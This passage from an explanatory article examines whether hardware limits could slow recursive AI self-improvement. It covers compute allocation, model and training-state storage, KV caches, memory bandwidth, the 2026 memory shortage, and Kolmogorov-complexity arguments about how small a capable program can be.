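# Hardware limits on recursive self-improvement: storage, copying and computing power in an intelligence explosion

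## Self-improvement and the hardware it runs on

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. If each round speeds up the next, the process becomes an intelligence explosion. An AI system is a program, and the chips it runs on can hold only so much data, move it only so fast and perform only so many operations a second. Discussions of an intelligence explosion often overlook these limits. A better program does not create more chips, so hardware could slow or stop an intelligence explosion. Hardware could also matter less than expected, because better programs get more out of existing chips.

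### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

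The last step is weaker than Good's "unquestionably" suggests. A machine that can design a better machine will not necessarily do so in less time than its own design took. Suppose each machine does research twice as fast as its predecessor, but each new design takes three times as much work. If the first redesign takes a year, the second takes eighteen months and the third more than two years, so the machines keep improving but each improvement takes longer. If each new design took only one and a half times as much work, the second redesign would take nine months and the third less than seven.

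*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematical models by nine economists to give two reasons why Good's explosion might not follow. Ideas may become harder to find, as in the example, or the process may run short of something that intelligence alone does not supply, such as human labor, data or computing power.

### Helping, automating and accelerating

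Much of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement comes from people using the term for different things. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems' capabilities, surveyed how the term is used and found that some people apply it to any feedback loop in which models' abilities help improve models, some only to fully autonomous improvement, and some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

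AI that merely helps with AI research is a feedback loop, which Cunningham and colleagues define as a system whose outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies have similar loops. For example, engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades without setting off an intelligence explosion.

AI that can do all of the research is a much stronger condition. The economists call it "R&D automatability", meaning that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. The cost condition matters for hardware because a system that needed a whole data center to replace one researcher would not qualify. Research could also be automatable without being automated, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the job. The AI company Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for roughly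 this stage. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes it as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI, with no growth in inputs from outside the loop. Steady exponential growth does not count. An AI system that became three times as efficient every year would be accelerating only if its yearly gain also grew, for example to fourfold the next year and sixfold the year after. This is what people usually mean by an "intelligence explosion", but Cunningham and colleagues reserve that term for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

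Full automation does not guarantee acceleration, as the example of redesigns that keep getting harder shows. Acceleration could also begin before full automation, while people still did a small part of the work, if AI sped up the rest enough.

A software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves through better algorithms alone on a fixed stock of chips, is the hardest test of hardware limits. It could be fast because nobody would have to build factories or power stations first. But if computing power ran short, the only solution would be to find algorithms that need less of it.

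### What a program needs from a machine

A computer needs four things to run a program. Disk storage, which is cheap and slow, keeps the program and its data when the power is off. Fast memory holds whatever the chip is working on. Data transfer moves numbers from that memory to the circuits that do arithmetic, and between chips when a program is too large for one. The fourth is computing power, the number of operations those circuits can carry out per second. A shortage of any one of these can hold up the program even when the machine has plenty of the other three.

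The leading AI systems are neural networks, and a trained network is usually called a model. Weights, the numbers set during training, make up almost all of its size. A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To produce a token, the chip turns the text so far into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

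Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. The chips run a passage of text through the network, compare its prediction for each token with the actual next token, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across trillions of tokens. In later stages the model attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Running the finished model, called inference, usually leaves the weights unchanged. A lab pays for training once and can then run as many copies as its chips can support. A copy here means one running stream of the model's work, and many copies can share a single stored set of weights.

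A hypothetical example shows how the four requirements differ. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, and runs on a chip that can transfer 5 trillion bytes and perform 1,000 trillion operations a second. The weights take up 100 gigabytes, which is little for a disk but a lot for fast memory. If every token uses every weight, the chip must read all 100 gigabytes to produce one token, which limits a single stream of text to 50 tokens a second. At about two operations per weight, the chip's arithmetic is fast enough for 5,000 tokens a second, so a chip with faster arithmetic would not speed up the stream. The arithmetic circuits would be idle 99% of the time unless the operator ran many streams at once and used each weight for all of them as it arrived.

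### Three uses for the same chips

AI research uses computing power, or "compute," in three ways. Training compute goes into producing the next model. Experimental compute goes into trial runs that test research ideas, for instance by training two small models that differ in one respect and comparing the results. Inference compute goes into running finished models, including, now, as researchers that write code, plan experiments and read the results.

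Final training runs may use less of an AI lab's compute than experiments do. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. How much compute labs use to run AI researchers is not public. It was probably little until coding agents became useful, and it has risen steeply since. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

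AI researchers, experiments and training all run largely on the same kind of chip, and each chip can do only one of these at a time. Suppose a lab with 100,000 chips uses 30,000 to run AI researchers, 50,000 for experiments and 20,000 for training. If it doubles its AI researchers by taking 30,000 chips from experiments, twice as many researchers will have only 20,000 chips to test their ideas, less than half as many as before. Hiring a human researcher does not in itself take chips away from experiments, although the new researcher will soon need some to test ideas. Paying customers also compete for chips, but their money buys new ones.

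### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a lab do more with the same chips. The usual measure of this gain is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a lab needs 1,000 chips for 100 days to train a model of a certain quality. A researcher then finds an algorithm that reaches the same quality with half the operations, which doubles the lab's effective compute. The lab can now train that model on 500 chips in the same time, or use all 1,000 to train a better model that would previously have needed 2,000.

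Cunningham and colleagues estimate that by 2026, matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 700 times less training than it originally had. For language models generally, they use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while the physical compute in training runs has grown four to five times a year since 2010. Together, those rates multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 each year. If the chips were held fixed, only the factor of three would remain. To keep up the old pace, AI researchers would then have to find improvements more than twice as fast as people have.

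The multiplication is valid only if a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale, which may not be true. One analysis the economists discuss found that efficiency in the main stage of training rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If the best algorithms help only in ever larger training runs, a lab with a fixed stock of chips could gain less and less from each new one it invents.

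### Where hardware could break the loop

In a simplified round of self-improvement, copies of the newest model look through past results and propose changes to how the lab builds models. Fast memory, data transfer and operations per second determine how many copies can run at once and how fast each one works. The lab then has to test these proposals, but it may have a thousand promising ideas and only enough compute to try ten. The ideas that survive testing go into a training run, which may occupy a large share of the chips for weeks or months. Finally, the lab has to store the new weights and send them to every machine that will use them.

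When the new model joins the research, its size affects how many copies the lab can run. If it is twice as large as the old one, each copy needs about twice the memory and arithmetic, so the same chips support about half as many copies. The next round then starts with fewer but more capable AI researchers. If the gain came from efficiency instead, the lab gets more researchers as well as better ones.

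Cunningham and colleagues model the strength of a self-improvement loop as the product of its links, where each link is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Because the links are multiplied, a single shortage can weaken the whole loop. If more capable AI researchers add almost nothing to progress because there is no spare capacity for experiments, a strong link from better algorithms to better models cannot make up for it. Whether the links together are strong enough for acceleration has to be measured, and the economists' own rough calibration suggested that they were not yet.

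A slower loop runs outside the self-improvement loop. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which support more training, experiments and AI researchers. This outer loop eases shortages in the inner one, but only as fast as factories and power grids can expand, and ultimately within the limits of physics. Anthropic says that chip fabrication, grid expansion and the bandwidth between chips could slow progress. It also expects that once AI systems build their own successors, the pace will depend entirely on the supply of compute, or on how quickly the systems find ways to use less of it.

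### How much AI research AI already does

AI already does part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It says the second figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Its experiments are more informative. When asked to speed up code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These gains come from using the same hardware more efficiently, though Anthropic cautions against reading them as speedups of real training runs.

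In another test, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise says the company now has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days, while people set the priorities and judge the results.

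The best outside evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's own help was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The range around that estimate was roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that current training methods improve AI most on tasks a computer can grade, and points to a study in which agents did badly on open-ended research questions. METR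 raised the same possibility. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and it found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back. This is evidence that hardware is not yet the binding limit. It is weaker evidence about whether software alone could drive an intelligence explosion, because it doesn't show how much the speedup depended on chips used for experiments and for running Claude.

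## How much a self-improving system has to store

A lab that runs a self-improvement loop has to store source code, the model's weights, the extra numbers that training needs, earlier versions of the model, training data, and the working memory of every running copy. The leading labs don't publish the sizes of their best models, so this section uses a hypothetical one. It has 10 trillion weights, or parameters, which take up one byte each, or 10 terabytes in total. It uses only 500 billion of them for each token.

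### Code and weights

Source code is the smallest item. A million lines of 40 characters take up 40 megabytes, while the weights take up 10 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. Older discussions of self-improvement often pictured a program that rewrites its own code, and Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* suggests that RSI could stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement". In a neural network, however, the weights hold what the system has learned, and the code mostly describes how to produce and use them. An AI researcher that changes a few lines of training code may end up replacing all the weights.

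The hypothetical model is a few times larger than the biggest open-weight models of 2026, which anyone can download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active per token. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), or about 4.5 bits per parameter, because Moonshot stores most of the weights in compressed form. The larger model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active.

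Models can improve without getting bigger. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 61.2% on a test of long coding tasks, compared with about 56% for K3. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters that performs about as well as DeepSeek's model with 1.6 trillion.

These models are "mixtures of experts". Each contains many alternative blocks, the experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 picks 16 out of 896. The operator has to keep every expert in fast memory, because the router may pick any of them for the next token, but the chips read only the chosen ones. The hypothetical model therefore needs enough memory for all 10 trillion parameters, but it reads and computes with only the 500 billion active ones for each token.

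### Training state, saved versions and data

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. The usual estimate is 16 bytes per parameter, an accounting that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) takes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into limited memory. The 16 bytes consist of:

- 2 bytes for the weight, in the low-precision form that the chips use for most of the arithmetic
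- 2 bytes for its gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would change the model's error
- 4 bytes for a high-precision master copy of the weight, because rounding would otherwise erase many small adjustments
- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, which a common training algorithm called Adam uses to set the size of each adjustment.

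For the hypothetical model, this comes to 160 terabytes. The lab must also store the intermediate results of each layer, and their size depends on how much text it processes at once. Labs split the training state across many chips, which reduces each chip's share but not the total (*Survey of Optimizers*, 2026).

Labs can reduce the total in other ways. Storing Adam's averages less precisely cuts them from eight bytes per weight to four or even two, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). DeepSeek trained most of V4 with Muon, which keeps one running average per weight instead of two. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cut the total from 16 bytes per weight to seven while preserving the model's quality. At seven bytes per weight, the hypothetical model's training state would shrink from 160 terabytes to 70.

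Labs also save snapshots during training so they can resume after a crash or go back if something goes wrong. A full snapshot takes 14 bytes per parameter by the count in *TierCheck* (2026), since it leaves out the gradients. That is 140 terabytes for the hypothetical model, so a hundred snapshots would take 14 petabytes, or 14,000 terabytes. After training, the lab needs only the weights, and it could keep a thousand finished versions in 10 petabytes.

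Training text takes up relatively little space. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens. Three bytes are enough to identify any token in a vocabulary the size of Kimi K3's, about 160,000 tokens, so 33 trillion tokens would take up about 100 terabytes. That is less than the hypothetical model's training state. Video and unfiltered web pages can take up far more.

### The working memory of a running copy

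Each running copy also needs memory for the text it is working on. In every layer, the chip computes two lists of numbers for each token. The key lets the chip measure how relevant that token is to later ones, and the value holds the information to pass on if it is relevant. Because the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, the program saves them instead of computing them again for every new token. This store is the key-value cache, or KV cache. Its size in bytes is:

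KV cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The factor of 2 covers keys and values. The number of KV heads is how many separate sets of keys and values each layer keeps, and the head size is how many numbers are in each key or value.

The *DeepSeek-V4* paper describes a common setup with eight KV heads, a head size of 128 and two bytes per number. This setup takes 4,096 bytes per token in each layer. If the hypothetical model has 100 layers (Kimi K3 has 93), each token adds about 410 kilobytes, and a copy with a million tokens in context needs 410 gigabytes. Two copies can share one set of weights, but if they are working on different texts, they need 820 gigabytes of cache in total.

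Better designs make the cache much smaller. DeepSeek-V4 merges the keys and values of neighboring tokens into single entries, merging far more of them in some layers than in others, and stores most of the numbers in one byte instead of two. With a million tokens, its cache is about 2% of the size of the common setup's. The same reduction would shrink the hypothetical model's cache to about 8 gigabytes. DeepSeek also stores some caches on disk, so the chips don't have to reprocess text that several requests begin with. An AI researcher that works on one problem for days builds up a lot of text, so savings like these strongly affect how many copies fit in a cluster.

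### Disk space and fast memory

Disk storage holds more data than fast memory but delivers it more slowly. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) compare a flash card, a form of disk storage, with a stack of HBM4, the newest generation of the high-bandwidth memory that sits next to an AI chip. The flash card holds 4,096 gigabytes and delivers 4 gigabytes a second, while the stack holds 48 gigabytes and delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second. A chip with eight of these stacks, the number on Nvidia's Rubin chips, would have 384 gigabytes of fast memory and could read about 13 terabytes a second.

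| Item, for the hypothetical model | Size | Flash cards to store it | Chips to hold it in fast memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 40 megabytes | 1 | not needed |
| Weights | 10 terabytes | 3 | 27 |
| Training state | 160 terabytes | 40 | 417 |
| One training snapshot | 140 terabytes | 35 | not needed |
| Training text | 100 terabytes | 25 | not needed |
| KV cache, a million tokens, common setup | 410 gigabytes | 1 | 2 |

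A data center with 100,000 of these chips and just one flash card per chip would have 410 petabytes of disk and 38 petabytes of fast memory. A hundred training snapshots would take up about 3% of the disk. The training state would fill 0.4% of the fast memory, and one set of weights less than 0.03%. A lab with a data center like this would have room for a model many times larger.

Fast memory fills up when the lab runs many copies. Each group of chips that runs the model needs its own set of weights, and each copy needs its own cache. A group of 27 chips would have 368 gigabytes left after loading the weights, which is too little for one cache of the common kind but enough for more than 40 compressed ones.

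Yampolskiy raises a different objection about storage. To model itself completely, a system would need all of its memory, leaving no room to record the result, and it would also have to model any memory it added. This would be a serious problem for a system that had to simulate itself fully before making any change. AI researchers can avoid it by treating the current weights as a file on a disk. They change the training code, train a new model on other chips and measure whether it does better.

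### Why bandwidth limits speed

Even when a model fits in memory, reading it takes time. The chips have to read the hypothetical model's 500 gigabytes of active weights to produce each token. Reading them from three flash cards would take about 42 seconds. The 27 chips can together read about 354 terabytes a second from fast memory, so they would need 1.4 milliseconds, which limits a single stream of text to about 700 tokens a second. The real speed would be lower, because the chosen experts are not spread evenly over the chips and the chips have to exchange results. A 410-gigabyte cache would also nearly double the amount of data to read.

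Running many streams at once lets them share each reading of the weights, but different tokens need different experts, so with enough streams the chips have to read nearly all 10 terabytes at every step. That takes 28 milliseconds and limits each stream to about 35 tokens a second. The chips produce far more text in total, but each stream runs more slowly. The operator can speed the streams up again by spreading the model over more chips.

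*XQuant* (2025) defines a chip's "ridge point" as its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. The ridge point of the chip in the earlier example with 100 billion weights is 200 operations per byte, while a single stream needs only about two.

Memory limits some of a lab's work more than the rest. In training, or when a model takes in a long document, the chips process many tokens together and use each weight many times each time they read it from memory. Ma and Patterson say that arithmetic is often the limit when a model takes in text, but memory is the limit when it generates text. AI researchers generate a lot of text as they reason and write code. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs, finds that reasoning models make memory bandwidth more important, and concludes that memory limits language models more than arithmetic does.

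Traffic between chips is another possible bottleneck. DeepSeek reduced this bottleneck by having chips send data for some experts while computing with others. It calculated that each gigabyte per second of connection speed is enough for about 6 trillion operations a second, and that any more than that brings little benefit. Ma and Patterson worry more about delay than volume, because chips that generate text exchange many small messages and have to wait for each one.

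### The gap between processors and memory

Processors have improved much faster than memory. Between 2012 and 2022, the speed of Nvidia's chips at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson. To run at full speed, a chip in 2022 therefore had to do nearly five times as many operations per byte transferred as one in 2012. The gap is probably wider for AI, which mostly uses less precise arithmetic that chipmakers have sped up even more.

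Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep growing. Memory makers used to quadruple the capacity of a memory chip every three to six years, but the latest fourfold gain, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten. High-bandwidth memory also became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, as taller stacks became harder to make. The price of ordinary memory fell by about half between 2022 and 2025.

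One proposed solution is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash chips the same way as fast memory. Ma and Patterson estimate that a stack could hold 512 gigabytes and read as fast as HBM4. Flash wears out after repeated writing, but that matters little for weights, which change only when the lab installs a new model. With eight such stacks per chip, the hypothetical model would fit on three chips instead of 27. But three chips would have only a ninth of the bandwidth, limiting a single stream to about 80 tokens a second. The KV cache, which changes with every token, would still need ordinary fast memory.

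### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory has also become scarce. The market research firm IDC described in *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) how demand from AI data centers had outgrown supply by late 2025. The shortage covers both DRAM, the chips used in fast memory, and NAND, the chips used in flash storage. In August 2026, IDC (2026) reported that the cost of both had risen more than 300% in a year, and it expected prices to keep rising until at least 2028.

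Gangwar (2026), *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, covers IDC's latest forecast. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity. IDC expects phone and PC shipments to each fall about 14% in 2026 and more than 10% again in 2027, with no relief before the second half of 2028.

So far the makers of phones and PCs have borne much of the shortage, and IDC expects new memory capacity to go to AI and servers first. But AI companies can't grow for long by taking memory from other buyers. If they already take half of the supply, taking the rest would only double their share, and any further growth would need new factories. The shortage makes every additional chip more expensive, though a lab keeps the memory in the chips it already has. According to the survey of chip designs, shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of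 the capacity to package it with processors have repeatedly limited AI chip production.

### Filling the storage

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Turing wrote that he would be surprised if playing it well took more than a billion binary digits (125 megabytes), at least against a blind opponent. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10 billion to a million billion digits, and Turing leaned toward the lower ones. The hypothetical model's weights contain 80,000 times as many digits as the billion Turing thought would be enough for the game.

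Turing expected storage to be easier to get than the program to fill it. He estimated that about sixty people, each writing a thousand digits a day, would need fifty years to write the program. He suggested building a simpler machine and teaching it instead, which is closer to how labs now produce weights.

Trying every possible set of weights would not work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers a model with 10 trillion parameters of just one bit each. Each additional parameter doubles the number of possible settings, so the total is 2 to the power of 10 trillion, a number with about three trillion digits. Even 300 parameters would have more possible settings than the observable universe has atoms. Trammell calculates that storing all the settings of the full model with today's technology would take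 a cube whose side length in kilometers would have more than a trillion digits.

Trammell argues against the idea that a lab with enough chips could run every possible experiment at once and choose the best result. Better hardware wouldn't make this feasible, because each added one-bit parameter doubles the number of possibilities, so a trillionfold increase in storage would make room for only about 40 more parameters. Yampolskiy also considers a search through all possible minds infeasible, but thinks brute force might find the starting program for self-improvement if that program were very small. A large computer could list all of the roughly one thousand trillion 50-bit programs, but 50 bits is only about six characters of text.

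None of this rules out improvement by a search that learns as it goes, and Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. A combination lock with 20 ten-digit dials has 100 billion billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief can open it in at most 200 tries. Gradients provide similar feedback during training by showing which small change to each weight would reduce the error. The lab has to store only the current weights and their training state, not all the alternatives. Gradients are less reliable than clicks and may never lead to the best possible weights, but self-improvement only requires each model to be better than the last.

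## How small a capable program can be

If a lab halves the size of a model without making it worse, each copy can write text faster and more copies fit on the same chips. Testing changes to a model also takes less computing power, because training one with half as many active weights on the same text takes about half as many operations. None of this requires new chips, so a lab short of hardware has a strong reason to look for smaller models.

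AI researchers mostly edit a model's short training code, changing the learning algorithm, the network design or the choice of data, rather than its large set of weights. They can also change finished weights directly, for example by rounding them, but nobody knows how to improve trillions of weights by reading and rewriting them one at a time. Researchers can edit a line of training code in seconds, but they need a training run to find out whether the edit helped.

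### Programs that contain their own description

A program that improves itself needs access to its own description. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this is possible. By his recursion theorem, for anything a computer can do with a program's text, there is a program that does it with its own text. Such a program doesn't need to contain a complete copy of its text, which would have to contain another copy, and so on forever.

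The simplest example is a program that prints itself, which programmers call a quine. This one, in the language Python, has 33 characters:

`exec(s:='print("exec(s:=%r)"%s)')`

The program stores the text between the single quotation marks as `s` and then runs it as code. That code prints `exec(s:=%r)` with the stored text in place of `%r`, which reproduces the whole program. The stored text doesn't have to contain itself, because it has a gap for the copy and an instruction to fill it.

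A programmer can add other instructions to the stored text, and each one takes up space only once. Self-description therefore adds a few dozen characters, however long the program gets. This answers part of Yampolskiy's objection that a system would need all of its memory to model itself. Holding a description takes almost no extra memory, although simulating the running program would still take a lot.

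### Kolmogorov complexity and Legg's theorem

The standard measure of how short a program can be is Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a piece of data x. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, roughly the length of the record itself. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

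Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, used this measure to work out how short a very general learner can be. Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, considered programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. Such a predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data. Even so, a predictor p that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself be about that complex:

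K(p) > n − c

Here c is a constant that does not depend on n or p.

For any predictor p, the proof constructs an infinite sequence that p gets wrong at every digit. Each digit is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the earlier digits. A program can generate this sequence using only p and a few lines of code that flip its guesses, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must be more complex than n, so K(p) + c must be greater than n.

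Legg's theorem shows that a few lines of code cannot learn every pattern, but it does not exclude a small program that learns the patterns people care about. Legg also showed that simple predictors can learn some sequences far more complex than themselves, such as a long random string that repeats forever.

The minimum size is also small, but it gives little idea of how large a useful model needs to be. Legg described a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that learns every sequence up to complexity n. A predictor of just over a megabyte could therefore learn any sequence that a one-megabyte program can generate. But it would have to run every program of up to a megabyte in parallel, and there are more than 2 to the power of 8 million of them. A useful model has to answer within seconds and after a limited amount of training.

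Legg also found that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematics can prove about powerful predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity. A system that required a proof before each change to itself could therefore get stuck. Labs avoid the problem by relying on tests, which need computing power.

### What a closed program can gain

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes how Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, models self-improving programs mathematically. In his model, a goal is a function that gives every possible output a score. A program has that goal if its score keeps rising as it gets more time to run, without ever reaching a maximum. Roughly, a second program improves on the first if it has the same goal and scores higher in the same time. A self-improving program writes a better program,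 which writes a better one still, and so on without end.

Mahoney proved that the complexity of these programs grows extremely slowly. To reproduce the nth program, one needs only the first program and the number n, because running the first program gives the second, running the second gives the third, and so on. Writing down n takes about log₂(n) bits, so:

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂(n) + a small correction

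After a billion rounds of self-improvement, the latest program can be at most a few dozen bits more complex than the first. Yampolskiy concludes that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The bound applies only to a program that takes in nothing from outside once it has started. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for a model of self-improvement and ruled out agents that receive outside information on how to improve. In a later exchange with a reader named Denis (*A model of RSI*, 2008), he said he wouldn't count machine learning, human education or evolution as recursive self-improvement. By that standard, what today's labs do doesn't count either, because they keep giving their models new data.

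Even a closed program can become much more capable, because complexity and capability are different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner is, its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that of the program that printed it. Adding random bits to a program increases its complexity without making it more capable.

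A comment on the LessWrong forum post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* gives a more familiar example. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. Its Kolmogorov complexity is nearly the same after one game as after 10²⁰ games, because the source code differs only in the number of games to play. But the version that has played 10²⁰ games is far better, and a user who wants a strong opponent now can't wait for the other version to catch up. Similarly, if the code and data of a trial training run determine its result, the result adds nothing to the lab's Kolmogorov complexity, but the lab still has to do the computing to learn the result.

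A closed program can't gain facts it has no way to deduce. The same commenter writes that if someone tosses a coin in secret, building a more intelligent successor won't reveal how it landed. Mahoney's bound limits what such a program can know about the outside world, but it does not stop the program from running faster, reasoning better or learning more from the data it already has.

### The argument from the genome

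The human genome suggests that a short program can produce general intelligence. It has about 3.1 billion letters of DNA. Each letter is one of four kinds and so takes two bits, which makes the whole genome about 775 megabytes. The hypothetical model's 10 terabytes of weights are almost 13,000 times larger. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons, far too many for the genome to encode individually. The genome must instead specify how a brain grows and learns, while experience supplies most of the detail. Turing made a similar guess in 1950 when he compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

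But a genome does nothing until a cell reads it and a growing body turns it into a brain. In effect, 775 megabytes is the length of the program in the language of living cells. Translating it into a language that computers can run might make it much longer, but nobody knows by how much. In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney suggested that the minimum might be the complexity of the hardware or programming language, plus a model of the environment, whose complexity is unknown.

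A human baby also needs decades of education to reach adult performance, as Yampolskiy notes. Evolution took a vast number of trials to find the genome. Yudkowsky's thought experiment uses 10⁴⁴ organisms, which is one estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth. A deliberate search might need far fewer trials, because evolution was not directed at intelligence, but a short program can still be very hard to find.

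The genome argument is convincing about code. The hypothetical lab's source code takes up 40 megabytes, about a twentieth of the size of the genome, so labs already train capable models with code smaller than the genome. But the genome's size is no reason to expect what is learned to be equally small. An adult brain has far more connections than the genome has letters, just as a trained model has far more weights than its code has characters.

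### How much knowledge fits in a weight

Researchers measure how much a model can store by training it on invented facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and workplace, mostly chosen at random so that a model could not guess one from another. They trained models on the biographies and used each model's accuracy to calculate how many bits it must have stored.

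*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which used the same kind of test, gives a figure of about 47.6 bits of information per person, not counting the name. For twenty million people, that is about 950 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could store about 2 bits per parameter, so a model with just under 500 million parameters could store all of this information.

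Models of many sizes and designs stored 2 bits per parameter, but only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, they stored only 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge at 100 appearances per fact, but only 1.3 times less at 1,000. Labeling the useful text, much as a web address identifies Wikipedia, cut the 20-fold loss to twofold. A lab can therefore fit more knowledge into a model of the same size by choosing and labeling its data carefully.

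*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues measured how much random data a model could memorize, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts that a model could retrieve to answer questions. Both figures imply that the storage a model needs grows in proportion to how much it has to know.

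Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. At 2 bits per parameter, the hypothetical model could hold 20 trillion bits, about 1,400 times as much as that smaller model. This is hard to achieve for obscure facts because each fact must appear 1,000 times during training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) discusses an estimate that memorizing Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters, although longer training might reduce that number.

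Mixtures of experts can store almost as much knowledge as ordinary models of the same total size. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, an ordinary model held only 1.3 times as much as one with 32 experts, which used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found the same pattern in real models, using 1,400 factual questions that ranged from easy to very obscure. Among mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while the number used for each token explained only 41%. A model's knowledge therefore depends more on its total size than on how much of it is used for each token.

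### Storing each weight in fewer bits

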